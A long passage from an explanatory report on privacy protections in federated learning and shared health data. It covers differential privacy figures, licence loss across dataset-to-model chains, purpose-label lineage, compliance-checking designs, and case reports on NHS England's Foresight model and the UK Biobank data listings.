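The attack works only if someone can link reports to one person, and Apple says it removes identifiers. Gadotti and colleagues reply that users then have to trust Apple to do so, although adding noise on the device is meant to make that trust unnecessary. This is a strong objection to how Apple describes its guarantee, but it is not evidence that Apple or anyone else has carried out the attack.

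A system can also leak less than its epsilon allows. Apple's encoding maps many emoji or websites to the same string of bits, which gives some protection that epsilon doesn't measure. Xu and Zhang cite research suggesting that differentially private models may be more private than the worst case. But a user can't tell how much more private they are, and a better attack could reduce the difference.

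NIST has tried to make claims about differential privacy easier to judge. It adopted the final version of its guidelines, SP 800-226, on 6 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*. In September 2025, NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* proposed a public database of deployed systems, an idea Dwork and others had put forward in 2019.

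Researchers at Harvard have already launched a working registry of how companies and agencies use differential privacy, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes an earlier prototype that recorded epsilon, the unit of privacy and where the noise is added. Recording these together would prevent some of the faulty comparisons above. NIST's own version has taken longer. Slides from the Privacy and Public Policy Conference list a planned launch around August 2026, though the group behind the proposal was still revising it in March, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

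A registry makes claims easier to find and compare, but it doesn't verify them. Apart from the two studies of Apple, most of these figures come from the organisations that run the systems. They have published enough detail for experts to check the calculations, and Gboard's new log also lets outsiders read the program. For the older Gboard models and VaultGemma, outsiders still have to trust that Google ran the training as described.

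### Hospitals and drug companies

Institutions have mostly federated to get better models, and some have succeeded. In 2021 a group of 20 hospitals and other institutions reported on EXAM, a federated model that predicts how much oxygen a Covid patient will need. Its average accuracy score across the sites was 16% higher than that of models each site had trained alone. In 2022 the FeTS project reported on a model for outlining brain tumours, trained at 71 sites on scans from 6,314 patients. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target. These results are good evidence that federation can improve accuracy, but they don't show how much the updates or models reveal about patients.

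In MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten rival drug companies trained models to predict how molecules behave, using more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements. They shared only the common layers of the network and combined the updates to those layers with secure aggregation. The final layers, which correspond to each company's own laboratory tests, stayed private. The project had its platform audited for privacy and security. All ten companies improved their models, with the largest gains in predicting drug safety and how the body processes a drug.

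This design keeps a company's list of tests from its rivals and hides its individual updates. But every partner receives common layers shaped by everyone's molecules, and could test those layers to find out whether particular molecules were used in training. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, so the companies also relied on testing and on their agreements with each other. In 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies began a federated project on protein structures, which also involves commercially confidential data. Several US cancer centres launched a federated platform for patient data the same year.

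*Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what partners promise each other. The network connects six sites, two of them hospitals, in five countries. Its members are joint controllers under the GDPR, meaning they jointly decide why and how the network processes data. Each must obtain the permits its own country requires. They have also signed a code of conduct that commits them to keeping data confidential, following data protection law and being open about a model's biases and limits. A separate consortium agreement sets out how they resolve disputes.

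The network also uses technical protections, including differential privacy and software that removes identifying details from clinical notes. But its first experiments used public medical texts, because the members wanted to test the system before risking sensitive data. The model found the names of diseases about equally well with two, four or six sites. These results show that the network functions, but they can't show whether patients' records would leak or whether a hospital would get a better model than it could train alone.

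Keeping the promises takes skilled staff at every site. Chomutare and colleagues say that for each training job, someone there has to thoroughly understand the code that will run on the site's computers. A Gboard phone automatically checks that the program it will send data to is in the public log, but a hospital needs a person to judge whether the code does what the partners agreed. The network couldn't always find the right expertise, and its funding was "not nearly enough".

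The members next plan to study whether their system is commercially viable. If Hospital B from the earlier example belonged to such a network, it would need to settle before training whether its partners could sell the model, because its patients did not agree to commercial use. A consortium agreement could forbid the sale.

Consumer systems seem to rely more on published numbers, and federations of institutions more on contracts, but the evidence for this is thin. The Nordic-Baltic network uses differential privacy and MELLODDY used secure aggregation, so neither depended on contracts alone. Institutions also have a practical reason to publish weaker numbers or none, since they often have fewer contributors. Gboard combines at least 6,500 phones per round, and even Portugal's 830,000 phones were too few to get the next-word model's epsilon below 13.69. The three hospitals in the example,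 by contrast, have 1,000 patients between them.

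## Tracking whether terms travel with data and models

A consortium agreement can forbid the sale of any model built with Hospital B's data, but the partners can follow it only if lineage records show which models those are. Most of the evidence on whether terms stay with data and models comes from public AI platforms, where developers share both under licences that researchers can track.

### Licences on public platforms

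*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers often use to fine-tune language models. Annotators looked for licences that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and applied the strictest terms if they found several for one dataset. More than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on GitHub or Hugging Face, platforms where developers share code, models and datasets. The team reduced that share to 30% by checking the original sources, so in many cases the creators had set terms that never reached the platform. Of the Hugging Face licences the team checked, 66% were in the wrong category of use, often a more permissive one than the creator had chosen.

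Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences further, into the software that uses the models. They collected metadata on about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for code that used any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only projects whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it, which left 136,375. They compared the licences at the two ends of each link, using their own compatibility rules and two older sets of rules.

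| Link | Links checked | Conflicts under their rules | Under the EU's rules | Under an earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to software | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to software | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The rates differ so much mainly because the older rules don't cover licences written for AI models, which may forbid uses such as surveillance. Replacing one of these licences with a permissive one accounted for 85% of the conflicts between models and software. The 35.5% is therefore the rate of conflicts under one reading of the licences, and no court has found breaches at that rate. Also, a permissive licence on software may cover only the developer's own code, with the model's terms still applying separately.

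For 86.4% of the conflicts between models and software, Jewitt and colleagues could find a licence that would have satisfied everyone. A model trained on non-commercial data is harder to fix, because relicensing the model doesn't change its training data.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. In the rest, permissive licences survived from the dataset to the application 95.1% of the time, but every category of licence with real restrictions survived less than 7% of the time. For example, developers had trained 89 models on the image dataset wukong100m, whose terms forbid commercial use and modified versions, and none of the models carried those terms forward.

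These chains come from the small part of Hugging Face that can be audited. Developers name the training data for only 7.1% of models there, and nobody knows whether those developers respect licences more or less than others do.

Developers often drop even the terms that are easiest to keep. A permissive licence requires little more than keeping its text and the copyright notice with the work. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5% of datasets with such a licence lacked the full text. Only 28% of the models trained on datasets with the proper notice kept that notice. However, 74% of the applications on GitHub had both a licence text and a copyright notice of their own. Software developers have had decades to build habits and tools for this, so the low rates for datasets may partly reflect how new the field is.

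Licences are a rough stand-in for promises to contributors. A licence comes from whoever claims rights in a dataset, which is rarely the people the data describe. Terms are also harder to preserve on a public platform, where anyone can upload a model without signing anything, than in a hospital federation, which has a few members who know each other. But a licence at least has a standard name and a field on the platform where developers can enter it. A promise to patients may exist only in a consent form at the hospital, so the next user of the data may be even less likely to see it.

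### Withdrawn datasets that survive in copies

The DukeMTMC dataset contained footage from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus, recorded in 2014 without the consent of the people in it. The university's researchers took it down in June 2019 after press coverage. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that afterwards people could still download the dataset and its derivatives, and scientists were still publishing work based on them.

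Peng and colleagues studied the image collections DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M (a face dataset) and Tiny Images after their creators had withdrawn them. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), they found copies on file-sharing sites and hundreds of uses in papers published months after the withdrawals. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) adds that many creators allow only non-commercial research but cannot enforce this once others hold the data.

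Use of a withdrawn dataset may decline with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and reports finding only four in December 2022. But its own search relied on Google, so it would have missed private projects and any that didn't name the dataset.

In these cases a whole dataset disappeared, the press covered it, and people still kept using it. When one patient withdraws from Hospital C, nobody announces it publicly, and a company holding a copy of the model can't find out unless somebody tells it.

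### How a label would follow the data

Lineage software can label each record with the uses its terms allow and the duties that come with them.

1. **Label the data at the source.** Hospital A marks its records "heart research only", B marks its own "medical research, no commercial use", and C marks its own "any use" with a duty to act on withdrawals.
2. **Carry the label through each step.** Whatever the software computes from a record inherits the record's label. A's cleaned tables are for heart research only, and so is its update of 0.2. The number itself contains no sign of this, so the software has to store the label beside it.
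3. **Combine the labels at a merge.** The shared model may serve only the uses that every source allows, and it takes on every source's duties.
4. **Check the label at each use.** Before anyone runs, adapts or shares the model, the software compares the proposed use with the label.

In symbols, the third step is

allowed uses of the model = (uses A allows) ∩ (uses B allows) ∩ (uses C allows)

duties on the model = (A's duties) ∪ (B's duties) ∪ (C's duties)

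The model's label is therefore "non-commercial heart research", with a duty to act when one of C's patients withdraws. To carry out that duty, the hospitals must also be able to search the record from a patient to every model the patient's data reached.

Any practical system also needs a person with the authority to remove the label from some results. Under a strict rule, even the hospitals' combined total of 1,000 patients could be used only for heart research, because they computed it using A's records. The dispute over whether a promise about records binds the model is largely about whether training should remove the label. People have to settle that question, and software can then apply their answer consistently.

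### What the strictest hospital costs the others

Once the labels are in place, the number of patients available depends on the project.

| Project | Hospitals whose terms allow it | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| A university's heart failure model | A, B and C | 1,000 |
| A university's dementia model | B and C | 900 |
| A drug company's heart model | A and C | 700 |
| An insurer's pricing model | C | 600 |

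One solution is to exclude the hospitals whose terms don't fit. The drug company would then train on A and C and lose the data from B's 300 patients. If B is the only rural hospital of the three, the model may also work less well for rural patients.

Another option is to **train a separate model** for each purpose. The drug company would have to start from parameters that B's data never influenced, not from the existing heart failure model. Separate models can also undo secure aggregation. Suppose one server runs both heart projects from the same starting model. The first-round totals are 500 with all three hospitals and 380 with only A and C, so the server can subtract to find B's contribution, 120. The two projects' patient counts differ by 300, and dividing 120 by 300 gives B's exact update, 0.4.

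The hospitals could save some work by training in order of strictness, starting with the least strict terms. C would train a model for any use. B and C would train a copy of it further into a non-commercial medical model, and all three hospitals would train a copy of that into the heart model. Each hospital's data would then flow only into models with terms at least as strict as its own. The border gate that Withanage and colleagues built for police forces works on a similar principle, and its accuracy on the restricted categories was 4.4 percentage points lower than in a federation that ignored the restriction. The withdrawal duty on C's data would still apply to all three models.

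The remaining solution is to ask patients for new consent. If 60 of Hospital A's 100 patients agreed to wider use, A could contribute those 60 records to the dementia model. This respects the patients' wishes best, but it takes time, some patients will have died or moved, and those who reply may differ medically from those who don't.

### Consent codes and Meta's data controls

Custodians of genetic data can already label it at the source with a standard called the Data Use Ontology. Hospital A could choose the code for research on a specific disease and add heart disease from a medical vocabulary. Such vocabularies group diseases into families, so software can work out that heart failure is a heart disease and dementia isn't. Hospital B could combine the codes for medical research and non-commercial use, and Hospital C could use "no restriction". The ontology also has codes for conditions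 such as ethics approval or a time limit, but none for C's right to withdraw.

In 2021 the ontology's developers reported that custodians were using it to label more than 200,000 datasets. Software can compare a researcher's request with these labels and advise the committee that decides on access. Labelling at the source is therefore practical on a large scale, but the count is not evidence that the labels reach the models researchers later train.

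Meta, which owns Facebook, has tackled the later steps inside its own systems. Facebook privacy engineers had described the problem in a 2021 internal document, which the news site Motherboard published the following year. They wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data" and therefore couldn't confidently promise outsiders that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. Facebook replied that the document left out many of its controls and didn't show that it was breaking privacy law.

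In August 2024, Meta's engineers described a system called Policy Zones. Engineers label a source of data with the purposes it may serve, and the system checks the label as programs read, copy and combine the data. If data are about to flow somewhere without a matching label, the system can block the flow. Engineers first run it in a mode that only records violations, so they can fix existing programs before blocking begins. Meta says it uses the system in both the code that responds to users and the software that processes stored data in bulk.

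This is a serious answer to the 2021 document, though the account comes from Meta itself. The system also depends on one company controlling every machine it runs on. Three hospitals and an insurer have no common owner who could install such a system on all their computers.

### Checks during federated training

There is little research on enforcing purposes in software. Borovits, Tamburri and van den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies of how developers build privacy into systems and found none that focused mainly on data minimisation and purpose limitation. Several recent designs do check compliance with some of a federation's rules during training.

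#### Proving that a contribution met a rule

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets each hospital prove that its contribution followed an agreed rule without showing its records. The hospital first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that ties it to one dataset without revealing the data. It then sends its update with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the committed data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The server also proves that it combined the recorded contributions with the right weights. An auditor can repeat all these checks later.

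George and colleagues tested rules on the quality of contributions. In the basic version, a hospital proves that its updated model makes few enough errors on its own data, and that it holds as many records as it claims. In a simulation with 100 participants, a fifth sent useless models in two of the rounds. Final accuracy was 49.4% when the server rejected contributions that broke the rule and 33.1% when it accepted everything. The researchers ran this simulation without the proofs, which they timed separately.

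A participant took 80 seconds to produce a proof for the basic rule and up to 640 seconds for more complicated rules, on a server with 32 virtual processors. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. But each proof covered only two or four small images of handwritten digits, and George and colleagues don't report how long a proof about 600 patients' records would take.

A hospital might adapt the method to cover permitted purposes by having each patient's consent code digitally signed and proving that every record in the envelope carries the right code. The tested rules wouldn't be enough, because they don't prove that the hospital trained on the records in the envelope. A hospital could train on other records and then show that the result works well on the permitted ones. George and colleagues say that a rule could cover all of local training but would take more computation.

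The participants also have to trust that someone set up the system's public parameters honestly, that the sealed data are genuine, and that the server doesn't leave out contributions before the official record begins. In the basic version, the update and the number of records are public, so the proof doesn't prevent the reconstruction attacks on updates. Another version encrypts the updates, but its rule checks only their size.

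#### Stopping a site whose approval has lapsed

Ethics committees approve a particular study for a limited time. If Hospital A's approval ends in June and the server isn't updated, A may keep training in July without permission. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform called FLA³, built to prevent this. Before each round, the server checks that the study is still valid, that the hospital's membership hasn't expired, and that the hospital's role allows it to train. If any check fails or the information is missing, the server refuses the hospital's contribution. It can sign its record of each decision so that later changes are detectable.

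All 47 test cases from the platform's own developers gave the expected result, including attempts to get around the check by leaving out information or sending it in the wrong form. The developers have installed the platform at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but live training is still pending approval.

In the meantime, Zhang and colleagues simulated a federation with 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres to predict iron deficiency. With federation, the average accuracy score was 0.872, the same as for a model trained on pooled data and higher than the 0.845 for centres working alone. These scores show that federation helped, but they don't measure the overhead of the checks, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much time the checks add.

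FLA³ relies on a central server to make the decisions and on people to write the rules and enter the approvals correctly. It treats the study's identification number as the purpose, so if someone sent out a dementia model under the heart study's number, these checks would let Hospital A train it. When Hospital A's approval lapses, the server can reject A's next update but doesn't remove what A has already contributed.

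#### Running only approved programs

Attested hardware lets participants check the program itself. When a protected machine starts, its processor measures its software, from the start-up settings to the program that will handle the data, and signs the result. *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a federation for agriculture, explains that participants can compare this signed measurement with a reference fingerprint of the published code. If someone has changed the program, the two won't match.

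Google's new system for training Gboard's models relies on this method. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a related system in which a phone checks only the service that holds the decryption keys, and that service checks the other servers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an earlier design that let users read the list of approved programs in their own phone's log. Outsiders might have had to inspect every phone to be sure of finding every list in use, so the design also includes a public log.

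An approved program can still do harm if the operator runs it repeatedly. *DIST-FL* (2026) warns that a malicious server can choose which participants to include and replay the aggregation step, even when that step runs on protected hardware. The server could then isolate one hospital's contribution by subtracting a total that excludes it from one that includes it.

Daly and colleagues limit such reruns by having the key service record which results a program has already released. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because releasing the round 200 model again with fresh noise would reveal more about the data than intended.

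The hardware hasn't slowed training overall. An English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the previous one, mostly because the server no longer waits for phones to become available. Google doesn't report how much computing time the protection adds. The largest model it has trained this way has 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected machines.

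Contributors have to trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on someone competent to read the published programs. In their 2024 retrospective, Daly and colleagues noted that outside researchers can confirm what the lists of approved programs guarantee only if the lists stay simple enough for people to understand. A fingerprint proves only which program ran, so a person still has to judge whether that program counts as heart research.

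#### What each design would catch

The table applies the three designs to problems the hospitals might face.

| Problem | PoCoFL, with the tested rules | FLA³ | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's ethics approval lapses | Misses it | Refuses A's next update | Misses it, unless the program checks approvals |
| The server sends A a dementia model | Misses it | Misses it if the server uses the heart study's number | Blocks it if the approved program fixes the task |
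| C trains on a patient who has withdrawn | Misses it | Misses it, because it checks hospitals rather than records | Misses it, unless the program checks a list of withdrawals |
| An insurer adapts the published model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A federation could combine the designs to cover more of these problems, but Kotevska and colleagues caution that each design's guarantees don't automatically hold in combination. An audit log that proves to a reviewer that everyone followed the rules may leak information if someone copies it into an ordinary data system. If a drug company wants to hide its participation from rivals, any lineage record that lists it is a risk.

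### Where the chain breaks

Inside one system, software can block access to a model that lacks its label, but once the hospitals publish the model, anyone who downloads it can delete the label. A fingerprint of the file would identify an exact copy, but the insurer can change the fingerprint by changing one parameter. The insurer could also use distillation, which trains a new model only on the old one's risk scores. The new file then doesn't resemble the old one, and the scores carry no label.

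An auditor might instead test the insurer's model for traces of the original training data. Membership inference has worked on some distilled models, but stronger privacy protection weakens this evidence. At a pure epsilon of 1, for example, the 73% limit on an attacker's certainty about one patient also applies to an auditor. Where that protection is strong, lineage has to depend on records that each owner keeps and passes on.

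Software companies already use two standard formats for such records, SPDX and CycloneDX, to list the components of their products. Both now have versions for AI that can describe the whole chain from dataset to application. But *Don't Trust the Label*, by Jewitt and colleagues, reports that no tool fills in these records automatically or follows licences from one platform to another. Better tools would help developers who want to respect the terms, but they would do less to stop an insurer that has a reason to leave the hospitals' model off its list.

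### Contracts and licences as the remaining tool

A contract binds a company rather than a file, so it still applies after the company renames, fine-tunes or distills the model. This is why Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to supplement labels with contractual terms or access controls. The hospitals' contract could forbid the buyer to distill the model or use it for insurance pricing, require the buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers, and let the hospitals inspect the buyer's records. It could also require the buyer to replace its copy when the hospitals retrain the model after a withdrawal.

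The hospitals could go further and keep the model on their own servers, where approved customers would send it questions. The hospitals would then have a record of every use and could cut off a customer that broke the terms. A customer could still train its own model on the answers, but the hospitals might notice an unusual number of questions.

Licences can have legal force too. In 2023, a court in Milan held that a company had lost its permission to use open-source software by ignoring the licence's conditions, so its commercial distribution of the software infringed copyright. Copyright also binds companies that have no contract with the copyright holder, so authors whose books Anthropic had obtained from pirate libraries could sue it. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

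That case helps patients less than the sum suggests. The court had found that training on the books was fair use and that the company did wrong by acquiring and keeping pirated copies, so the authors' rights in their books did not extend to the model. Patients are in a weaker position still, because they don't usually own copyright in their medical records and, like UK Biobank's volunteers, aren't normally parties to the contracts.

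A restriction can also be lost in a single careless handover. The terms of the language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct forbid commercial use, but Jewitt and colleagues found a published application that includes the model and has no licence. A business that picks up the application gets no warning of the restriction. The same could happen to the hospitals' model. If a university signs their contract and then posts the model online by mistake, the hospitals can sue the university, but an insurer that downloads the model is not bound by the contract.

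## Two case reports: Foresight and UK Biobank

Foresight, an AI model trained on NHS patients' records, and the 2026 sale listings of UK Biobank data both involved records that a custodian had pooled, not federated learning. In each case the custodian relied on approved purposes, de-identification, controlled access and contracts to protect the records. Federations rely on the same protections, and both cases tested them in practice.

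### A model trained on Covid data

Foresight predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training records covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the team used Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

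Some of the records came from family doctors (GPs). In 2020, NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, began collecting the coded medical history of every GP patient in England who hadn't opted out, for use only in work on Covid-19. The BHF Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), arranged the researchers' access. In May 2025, HDR UK announced that the team had trained Foresight. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs said they had not known that anyone was using the Covid data this way.

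GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the RCGP wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The two bodies' joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

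### Whether Foresight was Covid research

NHS England maintains that the team went through "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public, and that the model was meant to predict health outcomes after the pandemic. Neither the data nor the trained model left the secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but couldn't see the data, the model or its outputs.

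There is a reasonable scientific case for including heart attacks in a study of the pandemic's effects, because a pandemic also harms people who never catch the virus, for instance by delaying their operations. But almost any illness since 2020 could count as an indirect effect of Covid, and then the limit would exclude very little. NHS England's page lists "use cases beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim. That implies the existing work was within the limit, but also that the team was building a tool with much wider uses in mind.

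The campaign group medConfidential, which monitors how the NHS uses patients' records, disputes the approval itself. Its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), traces Foresight's permission to a 2020 project on heart disease and Covid. HDR UK treated that project as an umbrella under which its own board could approve others. NHS England had told the public that independent advisers review such projects and that a panel of doctors reviews any use of GP data. medConfidential found no sign of Foresight in either group's minutes.

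Its best evidence is HDR UK's published procedure, under which the charity's board decided whether each project was "approved, approved with conditions, or not approved". Minutes from June 2025 also show that NHS England suspended Foresight and ended this approval route. NHS England's independent advisers then reviewed the projects that HDR UK had approved but that hadn't yet started, and declined to support most of them. HDR UK rewrote its applications, and the advisers later accepted eight projects with a warning that published results must "flow from COVID-19 purposes". Foresight wasn't among those projects, so these decisions don't show how the advisers would have judged it.

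The answer also affects people who had opted out of research. NHS England did not apply the national opt-out to the pandemic data, under an emergency exception. If Foresight was not Covid research, that exception did not justify including those patients.

The ICO has looked at the case, but most of what is known about the outcome comes from medConfidential. Its *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the regulator held NHS England, rather than HDR UK, responsible for the data and accepted NHS England's position that this was a Covid project. It also reports that the ICO found the team had not followed NHS England's rules. Both could be true, since a project can have a permitted purpose and still skip a required review. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it.

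medConfidential argues that HDR UK misled the regulator about who made the decisions. It cites a preprint on Foresight from August 2026, in which the researchers tell anyone who wants access to the data to contact HDR UK first. That is thin evidence, because an organisation can receive applications without deciding them. The board's procedure is harder to explain away.

Foresight is still paused, and nobody has submitted it to the independent advisers. In the preprint, as medConfidential quotes it, the researchers write that they had trained several versions and measured their accuracy before the pause, but had not yet asked to export even summary results from the environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) therefore asks what the claims of success in 2025 were based on. The question is fair, since NHS England's page states that Foresight "demonstrates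 significant potential benefits".

### Pandemic-only data after the pandemic

medConfidential also claims that the government has since dropped the Covid-only limit. The limit came from a Direction, a legal instruction from the health secretary to the NHS body that collects the data. According to *The Adolescent Health Study*, a new Direction in 2026 "authorised reuse of the data". In medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, the group adds that UK Biobank and other "Approved Research Studies" can now reuse the data however they choose.

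The official evidence for this is incomplete. The Advisory Group on Data's *AGD minutes 4th June 2026* (2026) record a briefing on which Covid datasets have Directions in place and which need "an alternate Direction". So NHS England was revising the legal basis for at least some of the data, but the minutes don't show what the new Direction permits.

medConfidential doesn't quote the Direction in either article, and its own account counts against the broadest reading. It describes research on patients who never volunteered as still "under discussion", which suggests that the new Direction covers people who joined a study. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed that researchers could follow their health through their medical records. For them, the government would be replacing a general promise about pandemic data with a permission they had given separately. That is a much smaller change than opening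 57 million people's GP records to any research, and there is no good evidence that the government has done the latter.

Even the narrower change shows a weakness in this kind of promise. The health secretary set the Covid-only limit through a legal instruction and could replace that instruction with another.

### How UK Biobank's data reached a marketplace

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba group. UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's findings in June. Staff had found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or seemed related to it. Most offered analysis help or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer individual volunteers' records, and one of those advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers.

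The government announced the incident on 23 April. Science minister Ian Murray told Parliament that it was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation", according to The Record's *Medical data of 500,000 Britons put up for sale on Chinese website*. The committee's findings contradict that description in at least two of the three cases.

- **Second Xiangya Hospital.** A postgraduate who was not registered on the hospital's project used a registered colleague's credentials, exported the data and listed it for sale.
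- **Tongji Hospital.** A temporary employee, also unregistered, did the same through a registered researcher's account.
- **Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital.** A screenshot in the listing contained codes that UK Biobank had issued to this hospital's project. But the dataset that the hospital's lead researcher obtained from the seller had come from a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. The committee could not explain the mismatch.

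A fourth case, also from a tip-off, concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that trains people to analyse medical data. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not conclusively link the sample dataset to any project.

The credentials gave the sellers access to UK Biobank's Research Analysis Platform, where researchers were supposed to analyse volunteers' records without removing them. The platform marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable but let researchers download their results, which they need for publication. Someone could copy records into a new file, alter it and download it as if it were a research result. UK Biobank believes this happened in all three cases. UK Biobank's rules prohibited this, but no person or program checked the files before they were downloaded.

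UK Biobank knew about this gap. Loss of data was already its highest strategic risk, and in 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that the platform would not offer GP records until it had output checks. UK Biobank was still buying a system for these checks when the listings appeared.

The exposed records had no names, addresses or NHS numbers, but according to The Record, they included sex, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle. The platform never allowed anyone to download whole-genome sequences.

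### Twelve years of permitted downloads

Until 2024, most researchers could download UK Biobank's data without disguising anything. When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it sent them de-identified data to analyse on their own computers, as was normal at the time. Their institutions promised to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended. The platform opened to all researchers in 2021, but downloads continued alongside it until UK Biobank ended them, with some exceptions, in mid-2024.

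By then, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received downloads, and about 3,000 of those projects were still running. UK Biobank let those researchers keep their downloaded data until their contracts ended. In April 2026, about 1,200 of the projects had yet to finish. About 200 institutions also had exemptions from the new rule, mostly because the platform couldn't handle their analyses of medical images.

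About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted data after their contracts ended, so UK Biobank can't tell whether they did. medConfidential compares this with the roughly 1,500 institutions that downloaded data before the change and concludes that about half never confirm deletion. The committee doesn't specify whether all 700 are among the 1,500, so the true share may be different. Even a confirmation wouldn't prove deletion, because it is a statement from the institution that held the data.

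### Accidental postings and a test of anonymity

Researchers have also exposed volunteers' data by accident. Journals often require them to publish the code for their analysis, and some researchers have uploaded data files with it. These postings are most common on GitHub, but UK Biobank also checks Zenodo, Gitee and other sites. UK Biobank can ask for a file's removal, but others may already have copied it. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank has separately admitted to more than 500 such postings.

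The Guardian has reported a test in which someone re-identified a UK Biobank volunteer. UK Biobank replies that the volunteer actively cooperated, and that it knows of no participant identified without such help. It gives the rate as less than one in 500,000 over 14 years.

The point about cooperation is partly fair. A stranger would first need to find the facts that a cooperating volunteer supplies, but a relative, colleague or insurer may already have them. The rate is much weaker evidence because it counts only cases that UK Biobank has heard about, and anyone who deliberately identified a volunteer would be breaking the contract and have good reason to keep quiet. The committee itself found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the risk and asked for new research.

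### Nine recommendations

The committee recommended that UK Biobank:

1. tell its board about an incident within 24 hours
2. be able to contact every participant on the same day
3. commission an outside review of its security
4. review how it approves and monitors researchers, and how it punishes breaches
5. set up a security team to look for misuse and exposed data
6. get researchers to delete downloaded data, and audit whether they have done so
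7. stop anyone from taking participants' records off the platform
8. commission research into re-identification with other custodians, taking new AI models into account
9. reconsider how much risk of losing data it will accept

The sixth and seventh deal most directly with the leak. A check on the platform stops new copies from leaving, while deletion reduces the number already outside. But deletion depends on researchers' honesty, and an audit can't prove that nobody has kept a copy on another drive. The first two respond to delays in April, when the full board learned of the incident a week after the tip-off and many participants heard about it from the news before UK Biobank contacted them.

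### What the committee could not verify

The committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on the accounts of the institutions involved and had little opportunity to check them independently. For example, the institutions themselves confirmed that the Second Xiangya project had deleted its data and reported that Tongji Hospital had found no other copies. The committee also didn't know who the sellers were working for, if anyone. UK Biobank had obtained the platform's activity logs back to mid-2024, but the logs may be incomplete and staff were still reading them.

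Its belief that nobody bought the data is also uncertain. Xianyu doesn't deliver data itself, so a seller and buyer could have finished a deal elsewhere without leaving a record on the site. UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from one seller, and the lead researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang examined a dataset from another. At least two sellers were therefore able to pass data to someone else, whether or not anybody paid.

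The ICO is making enquiries about the incident, which UK Biobank reported on 17 April, and is conducting a separate criminal enquiry into whether a third party broke data protection law.

medConfidential objects that the investigation was too narrow. In an April message to participants, Collins, in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, had promised a "comprehensive and forensic" investigation. Collins is UK Biobank's chief executive. The committee's terms of reference covered the sale listings, so it did not investigate each of the 500 postings on code-sharing sites. Nor did it examine Yale University, which the minister had named in Parliament as having broken the rules. Two of its members interviewed seven executives and two participants in one day, and no other staff. UK Biobank's own general counsel served as the committee's secretary.

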